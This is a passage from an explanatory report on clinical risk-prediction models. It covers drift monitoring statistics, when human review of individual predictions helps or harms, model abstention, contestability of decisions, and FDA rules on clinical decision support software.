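where r is the true ratio. For a ratio of 0.8 this comes to 184 events, which takes about four quarters. A hospital that expects five events a quarter needs about 37 quarters, or more than nine years.

| True observed-to-expected ratio | Expected events needed | At 50 a quarter | At 5 a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 761 | 16 quarters | 153 quarters |
| 0.8 | 184 | 4 quarters | 37 quarters |
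| 0.5 | 26 | 1 quarter | 6 quarters |

The calculation assumes one test at the end. A hospital that tests each quarter separately at the 5% level has a 19% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, and each test has less than a one-in-three chance of detecting the fall from 50 to 40.

Individual review would hardly be faster for this kind of error. If the 50 expected events come from 500 patients, the true risk has fallen from 10% to 8%, and no doctor can see that difference in a patient. Monitoring is the better way for a large hospital to find such errors, though about 2,000 patients will have received a wrong risk estimate before it finds one. For a small hospital or a rare outcome, monitoring can find only gross errors within a reasonable time, so replacing review with monitoring gives patients very little protection.

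Small hospitals can pool their data. Ten hospitals that each expect five events a quarter expect 50 in total, and would detect a 20% fall across the group in about four quarters. A new drug that every hospital adopts could cause such a fall. But if the number falls from five to four at only one hospital, the pooled total falls from 50 to 49, and by the same calculation, detecting the change would take nearly 100 years. Faults in software and data entry are often local, so pooled monitoring can't replace input checks at each site.

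Very large systems have the opposite problem, because even trivial differences can be statistically significant. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of veterans who were admitted to hospital or died within 90 days rose from 3.76% to 3.88% in a year. With more than 5 million people in each year, chance can't explain the rise, but the model's performance showed no significant drift in that period. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* warns that users may see no point in pausing or updating a model because of differences that are statistically significant but clinically trivial. The thresholds for doing so should therefore depend on how an error would affect patients.

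### Models followed for several years

Cabanillas Silva and colleagues trained separate neural networks for delirium, sepsis and sudden kidney injury at each of two German hospitals, a community hospital and a centre for heart disease and diabetes. They then tested each network on later patients, from 2018 to 2021 at the community hospital and from 2019 to 2021 at the heart centre.

The c-statistics showed no significant change at either hospital. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium at the community hospital and slightly for sepsis at the heart centre. The alert rates differed more clearly:

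| Sepsis model | First year | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Community hospital: patients with sepsis | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Community hospital: patients with an alert | 11.9% | 17.2% |
| Heart centre: patients with sepsis | 3.7% | 3.9% |
| Heart centre: patients with an alert | 12.8% | 12.8% |

At the community hospital, alerts per patient rose by 45% although sepsis was no more common. The rise began before the pandemic. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues think the likely cause is that patients' records contained more observations, but records also grew at the heart centre, where alerts did not increase. A national average would have hidden this difference between the two hospitals.

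They conclude that the shifts did not affect the models' clinical usefulness, because they found no significant change in net benefit. This measure subtracts a penalty for false alarms from the share of patients whom the model correctly flags:

net benefit = true positives / N − (false positives / N) × t / (1 − t)

N is the number of patients and t is the risk at which an alert goes off. For sepsis at the community hospital, t was 2.67%, so each false alarm offsets 0.027 of a correct alert. If all 53 extra alerts per 1,000 patients were false, they would offset about 1.5 correct ones. That trade-off may be right for the patients, but the nurses who answer the alerts would still get 45% more of them and might begin to ignore them. The study was a simulation on past records, and most of its authors worked for Dedalus, which develops such models.

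Kolla and colleagues studied a model in national use, the Care Assessment Needs score. This logistic regression with fixed coefficients predicts whether a veteran will be admitted to hospital or die within 90 days. The Veterans Health Administration built it on data from 2016 and introduced it in January 2019. Among the 10% of veterans with the highest scores, the share who were admitted or died within 90 days fell from 18.3% in the first year of data to 14.3% in the last, so about 18,000 more people were wrongly marked as high-risk. To measure the effect of the pandemic, Kolla and colleagues compared the scores from the end of 2019 with those from the end of 2020. That period accounts for only 1.4 points of the four-point fall and about 7,000 of the extra false positives, so most of the decline came earlier.

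An alert-rate check would have been useless here. The score is a percentile, so 10% of veterans score above the 90th percentile every year, whatever happens to their health.

The score also worsened less than the fall suggests. The high-risk group contained about 48% of admissions and deaths in both years, so the score ranked veterans about as well as before. But the outcome became rarer, falling from 3.8% to 3.0% of veterans, which alone would have lowered the 18.3% to about 14.4%. Most of that drop had already appeared among veterans scored in December 2019, whose 90 days ended in March 2020, so people avoiding hospitals during the pandemic can explain only part of it.

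*Validation is not enough* (2026), a study of clinical AI systems after deployment, also found that calibration drift was an early sign of failure. Worse performance was more consistently associated with workflow signals than with changes in the patient population, which suggests that it is useful to log how staff use a model as well as which patients they use it on. None of these studies compared monitoring with individual review, so they show which errors monitoring can find but not whether patients are as safe when no one reviews each output.

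### Late outcomes and treatments that hide them

A ten-year risk prediction takes ten years to check in full, but some evidence arrives sooner. *Validation is not enough* recommends periodic calibration checks that use partial outcomes or substitute events. If a model can also predict the risk for the first year, a health service could compare that prediction with the heart attacks and strokes that occur within a year. This would test only the first-year predictions, so the service would still have to assume that the predictions for later years are right.

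Delays in reporting can look like drift. If 50 patients have an event but the hospital has recorded only 40 of them by the date of the report, the ratio is 0.8 and the model seems to overestimate risk. The report should include only patients whose follow-up is complete. Until then, the hospital depends on input and output checks. *Managing data shifts in clinical AI* describes a framework by Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) for detecting harmful shifts without using outcomes, though no such method can detect a change in risk that doesn't change the inputs.

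Treatment creates a harder problem because it can prevent the event that the model predicted. Feng and colleagues give the example of TREWS, a system that warns of septic shock and leads doctors to order antibiotics sooner. For a patient who received antibiotics, nobody can know what would have happened without them. Monitoring only untreated patients doesn't solve the problem, because they are mostly people with low predicted risks, so their c-statistic is a poor measure of the model's overall performance.

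Feng and colleagues show that calibration can still be monitored in untreated patients if one of two conditions holds. Suppose 1,000 patients have a predicted risk of 30% and doctors treat 600 of them.

- Under the first condition, the doctors' choice depends only on the predicted risk and other recorded facts that the monitoring allows for. The 400 untreated patients are then typical, and about 120 of them should have the event.
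- Under the second condition, doctors also use facts that nobody recorded, such as how ill a patient looks, but they always do so to the same extent. The untreated patients are then healthier than average, and perhaps only 22% have the event. The level is misleading, but a change in it is not. If it rises to 27%, the risk for all 1,000 patients has risen by the same five points.

The second condition fails if doctors change their habits. They might start to distrust the model just as it goes wrong and rely more on how patients look. When Feng and colleagues simulated this worst case, the chance of detecting the error fell by 30%.

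Feng and colleagues also simulated doctors who trusted the model so much that they treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. When the model's errors were concentrated among high-risk patients, the errors took much longer to detect, because hardly any of those patients remained untreated. This is a problem for a hospital that wants to replace review with monitoring, because doctors who review predictions sometimes disagree and withhold treatment, and those patients show what happens without it. A hospital that automatically treats everyone above a threshold loses this evidence for the patients whose treatment the model influences most. One remedy Feng and colleagues mention is to withhold the model's recommendations from doctors for some randomly chosen patients, where this is ethical.

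On real data, their chart raised an alarm during the pandemic for a locked model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. A version that the researchers continually retrained stayed well calibrated. Retraining can also delay an alarm, because it partly corrects the error while evidence is still accumulating. In a simulation with a large shift, retraining delayed the median alarm by 80 patients. The patients used for retraining must be different from those used for monitoring, or the chart's error rates no longer hold.

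### Tracing an alarm to its cause

When a change in the average of a points score sets off an alarm, staff can easily trace the change to individual items. The average score is found by multiplying each item's points by the share of patients who have that item, then adding the results. Suppose the average 2HELPS2B score at a hospital rises by 0.3. If the share of patients with a prior seizure, worth one point, has risen by 20 percentage points, that accounts for 0.2. If brief rhythmic discharges, worth two points, have become 5 percentage points more common, they account for the other 0.1. Staff can then check whether more prior seizures are being recorded because a new admission form includes a question about them. With a neural network, staff could see the same changes in the inputs but could only estimate how much each had changed the prediction.

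An alarm about outcomes is harder to trace to a cause, even with a readable formula. Kolla and colleagues found 19 inputs to the veterans' score whose distribution had shifted markedly, among them office visits, telephone consultations and blood pressure. When they retrained the model without these inputs, its performance drifted just as much. That makes sense if the main change was that the outcome became rarer, which no input recorded.

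A team with a regression model can also refit it on recent patients and see which coefficients have changed. A simulation reported in Physician's Weekly, based on deaths after lung transplants, compared refitting with checking whether the old model's predictions still matched the outcomes. Checking predictions, which works equally well for a black-box model, tended to detect changes sooner. Neither method did well when two parameters changed together. Refitting may therefore be more useful for explaining a change than for detecting it.

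### Fixed intervals and triggers

A hospital can revalidate its model on fixed dates or when monitoring triggers an alert. The veterans' surgery models were recalibrated 12 times, with eight of the recalibrations in 2014 and 2020 and none in 2015, 2019 or from 2021 to 2023. Yearly updates would have been too slow in some years and unnecessary in others. Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2020), where Davis and her colleagues work, describes updates on predefined schedules as inefficient and sometimes detrimental.

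Other results are more favorable to scheduled updates. Tanner and colleagues (2024) tested both approaches on a model of survival with cystic fibrosis and found that either was better than never updating. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that frequent recalibration performed best for the lung transplant model and was least sensitive to the exact interval. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* found that monthly retraining worked as well as weekly retraining and used a quarter of the computing.

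Setting a trigger requires deciding how far back to look. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* used the most recent 2,000 patients for its COVID-19 models. Using fewer patients would have tracked the pandemic more closely but made the estimates less reliable.

Courts and banks have dealt with the same choice. A 2019 California law requires agencies that use a pretrial risk tool to validate it at least once every three years. If police practice changed a month after a validation, the tool could give inaccurate risk estimates for almost three years without the agency breaking this rule. Judges' decisions can also hide outcomes, much as doctors' decisions do, because no one can observe whether a jailed defendant would have missed a court date if released.

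American bank regulators combined the two approaches in their 2011 guidance on model risk. They called for a review of each model at least once a year, continuous monitoring between reviews, and new validation after material changes. They also told banks to track how often staff overrule a model, since frequent overrides may mean that the model needs revision. A hospital can't use this check if its staff no longer review individual predictions.

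Combining a trigger with a fixed review date also suits hospitals, because the trigger can respond quickly and the fixed date still forces a check if the trigger fails. But a hospital with five expected events a quarter will have only 20 after a year, too few to reliably detect even a halving of the risk. Its yearly review should therefore use pooled outcomes and concentrate locally on whether the model's inputs still mean what they did.

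## When a person should still review an individual prediction

Monitoring can reveal an error that affects hundreds of patients, but a hospital can't use it to tell in advance that one patient's prediction will be wrong. A doctor who reviews that prediction might catch the mistake. But doctors might also reject correct predictions, so reviewing predictions can add errors as well as remove them.

### How review can add errors

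Suppose a model gives a yes-or-no answer, such as whether to keep a patient on the EEG, and is wrong in 5% of cases. Of 1,000 answers, 50 are wrong and 950 are right. A reviewer who catches half of the wrong answers corrects 25. If the reviewer also overturns 5% of the right answers, that adds 47.5 errors on average. Review then raises the total from 50 errors to 72.5, or from 5% to 7.25%.

The general formula is

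errors after review = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × v

where e is the model's error rate, c is the share of wrong answers the reviewer catches, and v is the share of right answers the reviewer overturns. Review reduces errors only if v is below c × e / (1 − e). If the reviewer catches half of the errors, the limits are:

| Model's error rate | Review helps only if the reviewer overturns fewer right answers than |
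|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 5.6% |
| 30% | 21.4% |

The more accurate the model, therefore, the fewer mistakes a reviewer can make before review does more harm than good. The last row allows more mistakes, but only if the reviewer catches half of the model's errors. That is unlikely for a model of reoffending with a 30% error rate, because many of its errors come from events that nobody could have foreseen.

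For yes-or-no answers, the condition means that more than half of the reviewer's overrides must be right. In the example, only 25 of 72.5 are right, or 34%.

This treats all errors as equally bad, but they may not be. Suppose the reviewer only adds monitoring, so each correct override catches a seizure that the hospital would have missed, and each mistaken one keeps a patient on the EEG for a needless day. If missing a seizure is three times as bad as a needless day, the 25 correct overrides prevent as much harm as 75 needless days would cause, which outweighs the harm from the 47.5 mistaken overrides.

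A hospital can test how well its reviewers judge the model's answers before deciding whether it needs them. For a trial period, the reviewers could record which answers they would overturn, and staff could later compare these records with the outcomes. All the patients would have to stay on the EEG, whatever the model or the reviewer recommended, or some seizures would go undetected. In a trial of 1,000 patients, the estimated share of right answers overturned would be accurate to within about 1.4 percentage points, but the estimated share of errors caught would be accurate only to within about 14, because there would be only 50 errors.

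### Clinical judgment and formulas

In a 1954 book, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of making a prediction from facts about a person, a clinician's judgment and a formula. In nearly all the studies he found, the formula did as well as the clinicians or better.

Meehl quoted a fellow psychologist, Gordon Allport, who objected that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that this particular delinquent has an 80% chance of reoffending. Allport was right that other facts about the boy may matter. But a court that sets the 80% aside has to rely on something else, and clinical judgment was usually no better.

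Later research supports Meehl. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially better in only 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. One likely reason for formulas' advantage is that people are good at collecting information but worse at combining it. The 2HELPS2B score divides the work this way, with a specialist reading the EEG and the card adding up the points.

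These studies compare a clinician with a formula. A reviewer has an easier job, because they see the formula's answer and can keep it. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as a reviewer would.

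They report the results as Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in performance in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, with a confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07). The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with:

- When people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46).
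- When the AI alone was better than people, adding a person made it worse (g = −0.54).

In one set of experiments, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 69%. When the task was to identify birds, people alone reached 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That seems plausible, and it means that review is most likely to do harm when the model predicts better than a hospital's doctors, which is also the hospital's best reason to adopt it.

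Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference, and neither did the type of participant. But the results varied widely between experiments, and the participants included crowdworkers and students as well as doctors. If an experiment gives people only the facts the AI has, it also can't measure how much a doctor gains by examining the patient.

More recent work on matching photographs of faces supports the same conclusion. In the earlier studies that *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026) reviewed, people with AI help never did better than the AI alone. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2023) asks why, apart from ethical and legal reasons, people should be involved at all if they would do best by always following the AI.

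### Whether a reviewer can tell that an answer is right

Reviewers would do less harm if they could recognise the right answers. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. This verification is a form of output review.

Fok and Weld's best example is a maze, where an AI states whether there is a way through and highlights a path. Finding a path is slow, but tracing a highlighted one is quick, so a person can accept the good answers at once and spend time only on the others. If the highlighted path runs through a wall, the person still can't conclude that there is no way through, because there may be another path. And if the question is which of three exits is nearest, seeing the path to one hardly helps. Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest path to each.

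One list covers 29 results from experiments on decisions made with AI advice and explanations. In five, people working with the AI clearly did better than either did alone, and in all five the explanation let people check the AI's answer. In three more, people working with the AI also did better than either alone, but they did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The other 21 showed no such gain, including studies of sepsis treatment and reoffending and the experiment on property prices by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues.

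The perfect match is weaker evidence than it looks because Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed a check. The five successes were a maze task and four kinds of question answering, in which the right answer already exists, whereas a seizure prediction is about something that hasn't happened yet. A doctor who sees a 2HELPS2B score of 2 can confirm both findings on the EEG and redo the sum, which may expose a wrong input. But the doctor can't tell from the card whether the patient will have a seizure, or whether the true risk is 27%.

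Fok and Weld don't expect the coefficients of a readable model to help much with individual decisions. Coefficients describe how the model reached its answer, but even a faithful description may not help the reader judge whether the answer is right.

An explanation can sometimes reveal an obvious mistake. For example, a dermatologist might see that a system relied on pixels far from the lesion. Fok and Weld think such cases are rare, because wrong answers often come with plausible explanations. A prediction can also be correct even when its explanation is bad. A radiologist who sees that a network diagnosed pneumonia from the word "portable" on an X-ray will want to reject the diagnosis, but patients who need a portable machine are often very ill, and this one may have pneumonia.

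### Judging reliance by what was known at the time

Researchers often say that people rely on an AI appropriately if they accept its right answers and reject its wrong ones. Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance and think it is a poor standard because nobody can apply it until the outcome is known. Two loan applicants may have identical records and get the same recommendation, but one defaults and the other repays. By this standard, a clerk who followed both recommendations relied on the AI appropriately for one applicant and inappropriately for the other.

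They prefer strategy-graded reliance, which means following the AI when it is expected to do better than the person. By this standard, a hospital can be right to act on a prediction that turns out to be wrong. If 3.1% of patients with a 2HELPS2B score of 0 have a seizure after coming off the EEG, and the hospital's doctors would have been less accurate at choosing which patients to take off it, one such seizure doesn't show that a doctor should have reviewed the score.

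This is the best argument for using a validated model without review, but it depends on what "expected" takes into account. A model may be more accurate than doctors overall but less accurate for patients whom a doctor can recognise. Fok and Weld compare this with a camera's automatic exposure, which experienced photographers switch off in snow because they know it goes wrong there. The decision to review a prediction can also depend on the prediction itself. If a model rarely raises a false alarm but often misses cases, a hospital could accept its alarms and have a doctor check the patients it clears.

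### Broken legs and other reasons to involve a person

Meehl gave a famous example of when to overrule a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain man will go to the cinema tonight, and we learn that he has just broken his leg. We should ignore the formula, because he almost certainly won't go. The formula has no term for broken legs because they are too rare to appear much in the data.

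Software can't check for a fact that nobody records, so someone who knows the patient has to report it. But doctors may think they see such facts often, while Meehl expected real ones to be rare. His broken-leg example suggests a strict test: the fact should be easy to confirm, absent from the formula and close to decisive. A doctor's unease about how a patient looks is absent from the formula, but it fails the test because it is far from decisive. It may still be informative, and a hospital can find out by recording the reason for each override and counting how often each reason proves right. A reason that keeps proving right should become a new item in the formula or a standing exception, like the MELD score exceptions that some liver cancer patients can get.

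Other cases are easier for software to find, such as patients who differ from everyone in the validation study. If the request form gives the reason for the EEG, the software can recognise the cardiac arrest patients whom the 2HELPS2B developers excluded, and hold their scores for a doctor. The software needs to check combinations of inputs as well as each input's range, because a study might include many 85-year-olds and many people on dialysis but no 85-year-old on dialysis. It could count the similar patients in the validation data and hold the prediction if there were fewer than, say, 50.

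Missing or doubtful data are another reason to hold a prediction, much as laboratories hold doubtful results. With a points score, the software can first work out whether the doubt matters. Suppose the person reading the EEG isn't sure about a one-point item. If the other items add up to 2, the total is either 2 or 3, and the doubt doesn't need to be settled because the 2020 flow chart recommends at least 24 hours of monitoring for both. If the other items add up to 0, the total is either 0 or 1, and the EEG needs a second reader because the patient gets either no further monitoring or 12 hours. An advantage of transparent models is that staff can see for themselves which doubts could change the decision.

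Holding only some predictions for review also gives reviewers more time for each one. Doctors with ten hours to review 1,000 predictions can spend 36 seconds on each, but if the rules hold only 150, they can spend four minutes on each.

What reviewers see also matters. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that a recommendation makes people fix on one option, so that some follow it blindly and others ignore it. He proposes that software instead present evidence for and against each option and leave the choice to the person. For a 2HELPS2B score held for review, the screen could list the findings that point towards seizures and those that point away, and show the total only after the doctor has said how long to monitor.

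The evidence for such designs is modest so far. Miller cites experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which measures such as making people decide before they saw the AI's answer slightly reduced over-reliance. Overall performance did not improve significantly, and participants liked these measures least. Miller recommends his own approach for infrequent, high-stakes decisions where people have time to consider the options, so it suits a few cases held for review better than a review of every prediction.

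### Letting the model abstain

A hospital can also send a patient to a doctor when the model is too uncertain to make a prediction. The model makes a prediction only when its chance of being right reaches a threshold, and the share of patients who get a prediction is called its coverage. A stricter threshold makes the remaining predictions more accurate but lowers the coverage.

Suppose a well-calibrated model assigns a 2% risk of an event to 500 of 1,000 patients, 10% to 250, 40% to 100, 60% to 50 and 90% to 100. It predicts an event whenever the risk is above 50%.

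| The model answers if its chance of being right is at least | Patients it answers for | Errors among them | Patients sent to a doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | 105 (10.5%) | 0 |
| 85% | 850 | 45 (5.3%) | 150 |
| 95% | 500 | 10 (2.0%) | 500 |

The falling error rate in the third column is misleading on its own, because the patients sent to a doctor still need a decision. With a threshold of 85%, the model sends doctors 150 patients, 60 of whom it would have gotten wrong. The total number of errors falls from 105 to 90 if the doctors are wrong about 45 of these patients, but rises to 115 if they are wrong about 70. Borderline patients may be hard for doctors too, so a hospital should measure how often its doctors are wrong about them before it chooses a threshold.

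Raising the threshold from 85% to 95% sends another 350 patients to the doctors, and the model would have been wrong about only 35 of them. The doctors would need an error rate below 10% to do better. Few doctors are that accurate with patients they can barely tell apart, so the stricter threshold could easily produce more errors while taking up far more of the doctors' time.

Abstention doesn't catch broken-leg cases, where the formula omits a decisive fact about the patient, because a confident prediction can still be wrong. Such a patient may have a predicted risk of 2%, and the model won't abstain. It also won't abstain if its calibration drifts and the true risk for the 2% group rises to 6%. A model with an abstention threshold therefore still needs the holding rules and monitoring.

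### The claim to contest a decision

A person who has received a wrong decision has a complaint that a low error rate doesn't resolve. If a model makes 10,000 decisions and 95% are right, that record may justify using the model, but 500 people have still received a wrong decision.

In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish between whether an institution is justified in using a model and whether a person can contest a particular decision. The justification depends on the model's overall record, which the developers and the institution must show is good. Contestability concerns one decision, and Huang and Grote define it as giving people information they can use as a basis for demanding that an institution revoke a decision about them. The affected person has to find the error in that decision.

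In one published example, a model with 95% accuracy predicts that a vegan called Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue. It would not have predicted this if he ate meat. Vegan diets often contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder in which people tend to have too much iron, and the model doesn't have this information. He can therefore argue that he is probably among the 5% for whom the model is wrong.

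Huang and Grote ask only that Yaojun's evidence be strong enough to trigger a review. It doesn't have to be strong enough to overturn the decision. Their example shows why this is sensible. Thalassaemia can itself cause anaemia and fatigue, so a doctor who looked into Yaojun's case might keep the prediction for a different reason, but Yaojun would still have been right to ask for the review.

Huang and Grote assume that the model is opaque and that no person takes part in the decision. People then have to learn about the model by testing how its prediction would change if some fact about them were different. An institution could choose to reveal only the harmless results, so Huang and Grote propose that people should be able to run their own tests, with help from a case worker. They accept that institutions may have to limit the number of tests, because outsiders could use the results to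 reconstruct the model or infer private information.

A published transparent model makes it much easier for people to contest predictions about them. A 19-year-old man with no prior offences can read the CORELS list and see that it predicts his arrest but wouldn't predict the arrest of a woman with the same age and record. He can raise this with a judge without asking anyone's permission. But he can't learn from the list which other facts matter to his case, so he might still need a case worker or a lawyer.

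To catch data errors, Huang and Grote recommend checking the records with the person they describe, which is simpler than explaining the prediction. In their example, a bank refuses a mortgage because its records overstate an applicant's debts relative to her income, when it could have asked her to confirm the figures first. A GP practice could do the same with QRISK2 by showing patients the conditions that the calculator has taken from their records. A woman with rheumatoid arthritis would have a good chance of noticing if it was missing, even if her doctor saw nothing odd in her score.

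Reviewing only contested decisions can also reduce errors when reviewing every decision would increase them. Suppose 40% of the 500 people with wrong decisions contest them, and so do 2% of the 9,500 people with correct ones. The reviewer would then check 390 cases, 200 of them wrong. The reviewer from the first example, who catches half of the errors and overturns 5% of correct decisions, would fix 100 decisions and wrongly overturn about 10. Errors would fall from 500 to about 410. If the same reviewer checked all 10,000 decisions, errors would rise to 725.

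Reviewing a prediction only when someone contests it depends on people knowing that something is wrong. A refused borrower knows about the refusal, but a patient who was taken off the EEG after an hour and then had silent seizures doesn't know there is anything to complain about. People with time, education or a lawyer are also more likely to contest a decision, so a hospital or court that reviews only contested cases will correct more errors for them than for everyone else.

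## Which medical rules require review of each output

A hospital can measure whether its reviewers remove more errors than they add, but the requirements of medical device law mostly don't depend on the result. The law regulates the companies that sell software, not the doctors who use it, so none of the rules below directly requires a doctor to review each risk score. But American law exempts some software from device regulation if doctors can review its recommendations.

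### The American exemption for decision support

In the United States, software that helps to diagnose, treat or prevent disease is normally a medical device, and its maker may need the FDA's permission to sell it. In December 2016, Congress exempted some of this software in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The text is on govinfo, the government's archive of official documents. To qualify, software has to meet four criteria:

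1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that measures the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently, and its maker does not intend the professional to "rely primarily" on them when deciding about a patient.

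The last criterion conflicts with the argument for validating a transparent model once, which holds that doctors can stop reviewing predictions because people have read the model. The Act lets a company avoid device regulation because doctors can examine the basis of each recommendation and the company intends them to use their own judgment. A company would therefore lose the exemption if it advertised its score as so transparent that nobody needs to review the results.

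The government can also bring exempt software back under the device rules if it finds that using the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. It must publish its evidence and allow at least 30 days for comment. Among other factors, it must consider whether professionals have a reasonable opportunity to review the basis of the recommendation.

### Which inputs the software may use

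The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the four criteria. This version replaced the 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026, and the FDA made a small correction on 29 January. The guidance does not bind the agency or companies, but it shows which products the FDA intends to regulate.

A single blood glucose result counts as medical information, so exempt software may use it. Readings from a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern, so software that analyses them is a device. The FDA also treats hourly oxygen readings and the intervals between a few successive heartbeats as patterns. Exempt software may use a radiologist's written report, which is medical information, but may not analyse the scan, which is an image.

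By the same reasoning, a program that adds up 2HELPS2B points from findings a specialist has typed in uses medical information. A program that detects the discharges in the EEG analyses a signal, so it is a device even if it then adds up the same six items.

### Risk scores, single recommendations and simple calculators

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA treated a risk score for a specific disease as a specific diagnostic output, so software that produced one could not be exempt. The lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency has deleted this statement. But the agency has not said that risk scores are exempt. Software still fails the third criterion if it gives a specific output or directive. The FDA now says only that it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets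 the other criteria.

This policy is called enforcement discretion. For now, it has the same effect for a company as an exemption, but Gonzalez and Newberger note that the FDA can withdraw the policy. They also find it unclear why the agency didn't broaden its reading of the criterion instead.

The FDA gives pairs of examples to show where the policy stops:

| Software | FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules | FDA regulates it as a device |
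|---|---|---|
| Heart risk | Predicts future events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts an event in the next 24 hours, or uses genetic variants with no established relevance |
| Lung transplants | Estimates deaths and complications 90 days and one year after surgery | Predicts death during surgery or in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate care |
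| Back pain | Recommends one course of care for chronic low back pain | Recommends care for acute pain after an injury |
| Infections | Recommends one antibiotic from symptoms, hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |

These examples leave a gap between 24 hours and 90 days, and Gonzalez and Newberger say it isn't clear how far ahead a heart prediction must extend to benefit from the policy. The 2HELPS2B score falls in this gap because it concerns seizures over roughly the next 72 hours.

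The FDA says in its *Digital Health Policy Navigator*, an online guide for developers, that it is unlikely to enforce the device rules for simple calculations that medical schools teach and doctors routinely use. Its examples include body mass index, the Glasgow Coma Scale for consciousness and the Apgar score for newborns.

This is the closest American policy comes to favouring a score for its simplicity. But the calculation must also be familiar, so a new score might not qualify even if it is easy to add up. None of the FDA's seven examples gives a patient's probability of an event. Most describe the patient's present condition, which a doctor can check by examining the patient.

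### What a doctor needs in order to review the basis

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling provide:

- the purpose of the software, and the users and patients it is for
- the inputs it needs, how to obtain them, and how good the data must be
- a plain-language account of how the algorithm works, what data it came from, and how it performed in validation studies
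- relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected inputs

A points card gives doctors only part of this. They can see the items and the arithmetic on the 2HELPS2B card, but not which patients its developers excluded. A company selling the score as software would need to add such facts and the results of the validation studies.

The model doesn't have to be simple. The FDA accepts a summary of the model's general approach, which may be machine learning, and applies the same recommendations to proprietary software. A black box could therefore qualify in principle, if its maker disclosed enough about the inputs, the data and the reasons for each recommendation. Gonzalez and Newberger think the FDA asks for less detail in the 2026 text than in the previous version.

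Doctors still need a minimum of information about how software reaches its recommendations. In one of the FDA's examples, software suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites. The use isn't urgent, and the doctors have the time and training to assess the evidence. But the FDA regulates the software as a device because the doctors can't tell which facts it takes from the record, whether the validation data were independent of the training data, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

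Software for urgent decisions also fails the review requirement, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its output. A program that raises an alarm for sepsis is a device even if it uses a points score that a nurse could add up.

The FDA's concern is automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. The agency says this bias grows when people must act quickly, and cites a 2004 paper from an aeronautics conference. The Senate HELP Committee's *Letter to FDA on Clinical Decision Support* (2024) had already raised the fair question of what evidence on automation bias the agency had reviewed. In the more recent experiments pooled by Vaccaro and colleagues, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone. These results give some support to the FDA's doubts about review under pressure, but they also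 suggest that a doctor with plenty of time may not be a dependable safeguard.

### The same score as advice and as a trigger

Suppose an American company builds two products on a formula that, like QRISK2, predicts a patient's ten-year risk of heart attack and stroke. The first shows a doctor that a patient's risk is 11%, along with the inputs, the formula, the validation results and the treatment options. The doctor decides whether to offer statins. This product closely resembles the FDA's example of a heart risk score, so the agency probably wouldn't enforce the device rules.

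The second product sends a statin prescription to the pharmacy whenever the risk is above 10%. It is a device because its directive replaces the doctor's judgment and nobody reviews the result before the pharmacy acts, even though it uses the same formula and the company has published every coefficient. A third version that sent its advice straight to patients would also be a device, because the exemption covers only recommendations to professionals.

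2HELPS2B is harder to classify. Software that automatically takes patients off the EEG at a score of 0 is clearly a device. If the software only advises a neurologist, its status depends on whether the FDA considers the decision time-critical. The neurologist usually has more time than a doctor treating a stroke, but can't put the decision off for a week.

A model can also fall outside device law because of its purpose, with no condition about review. Another part of section 520(o) excludes software for the administrative support of a health care facility. That exclusion would probably cover a model that a hospital used only to predict admissions for nurse scheduling, even if no one reviewed the predictions for individual patients.

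The automatic versions are legal if their makers satisfy the FDA that the software is safe and effective when used automatically. By 2018, one company had done this with a system far harder to interpret than a points card.

### The retinopathy system that works without a clinician's reading

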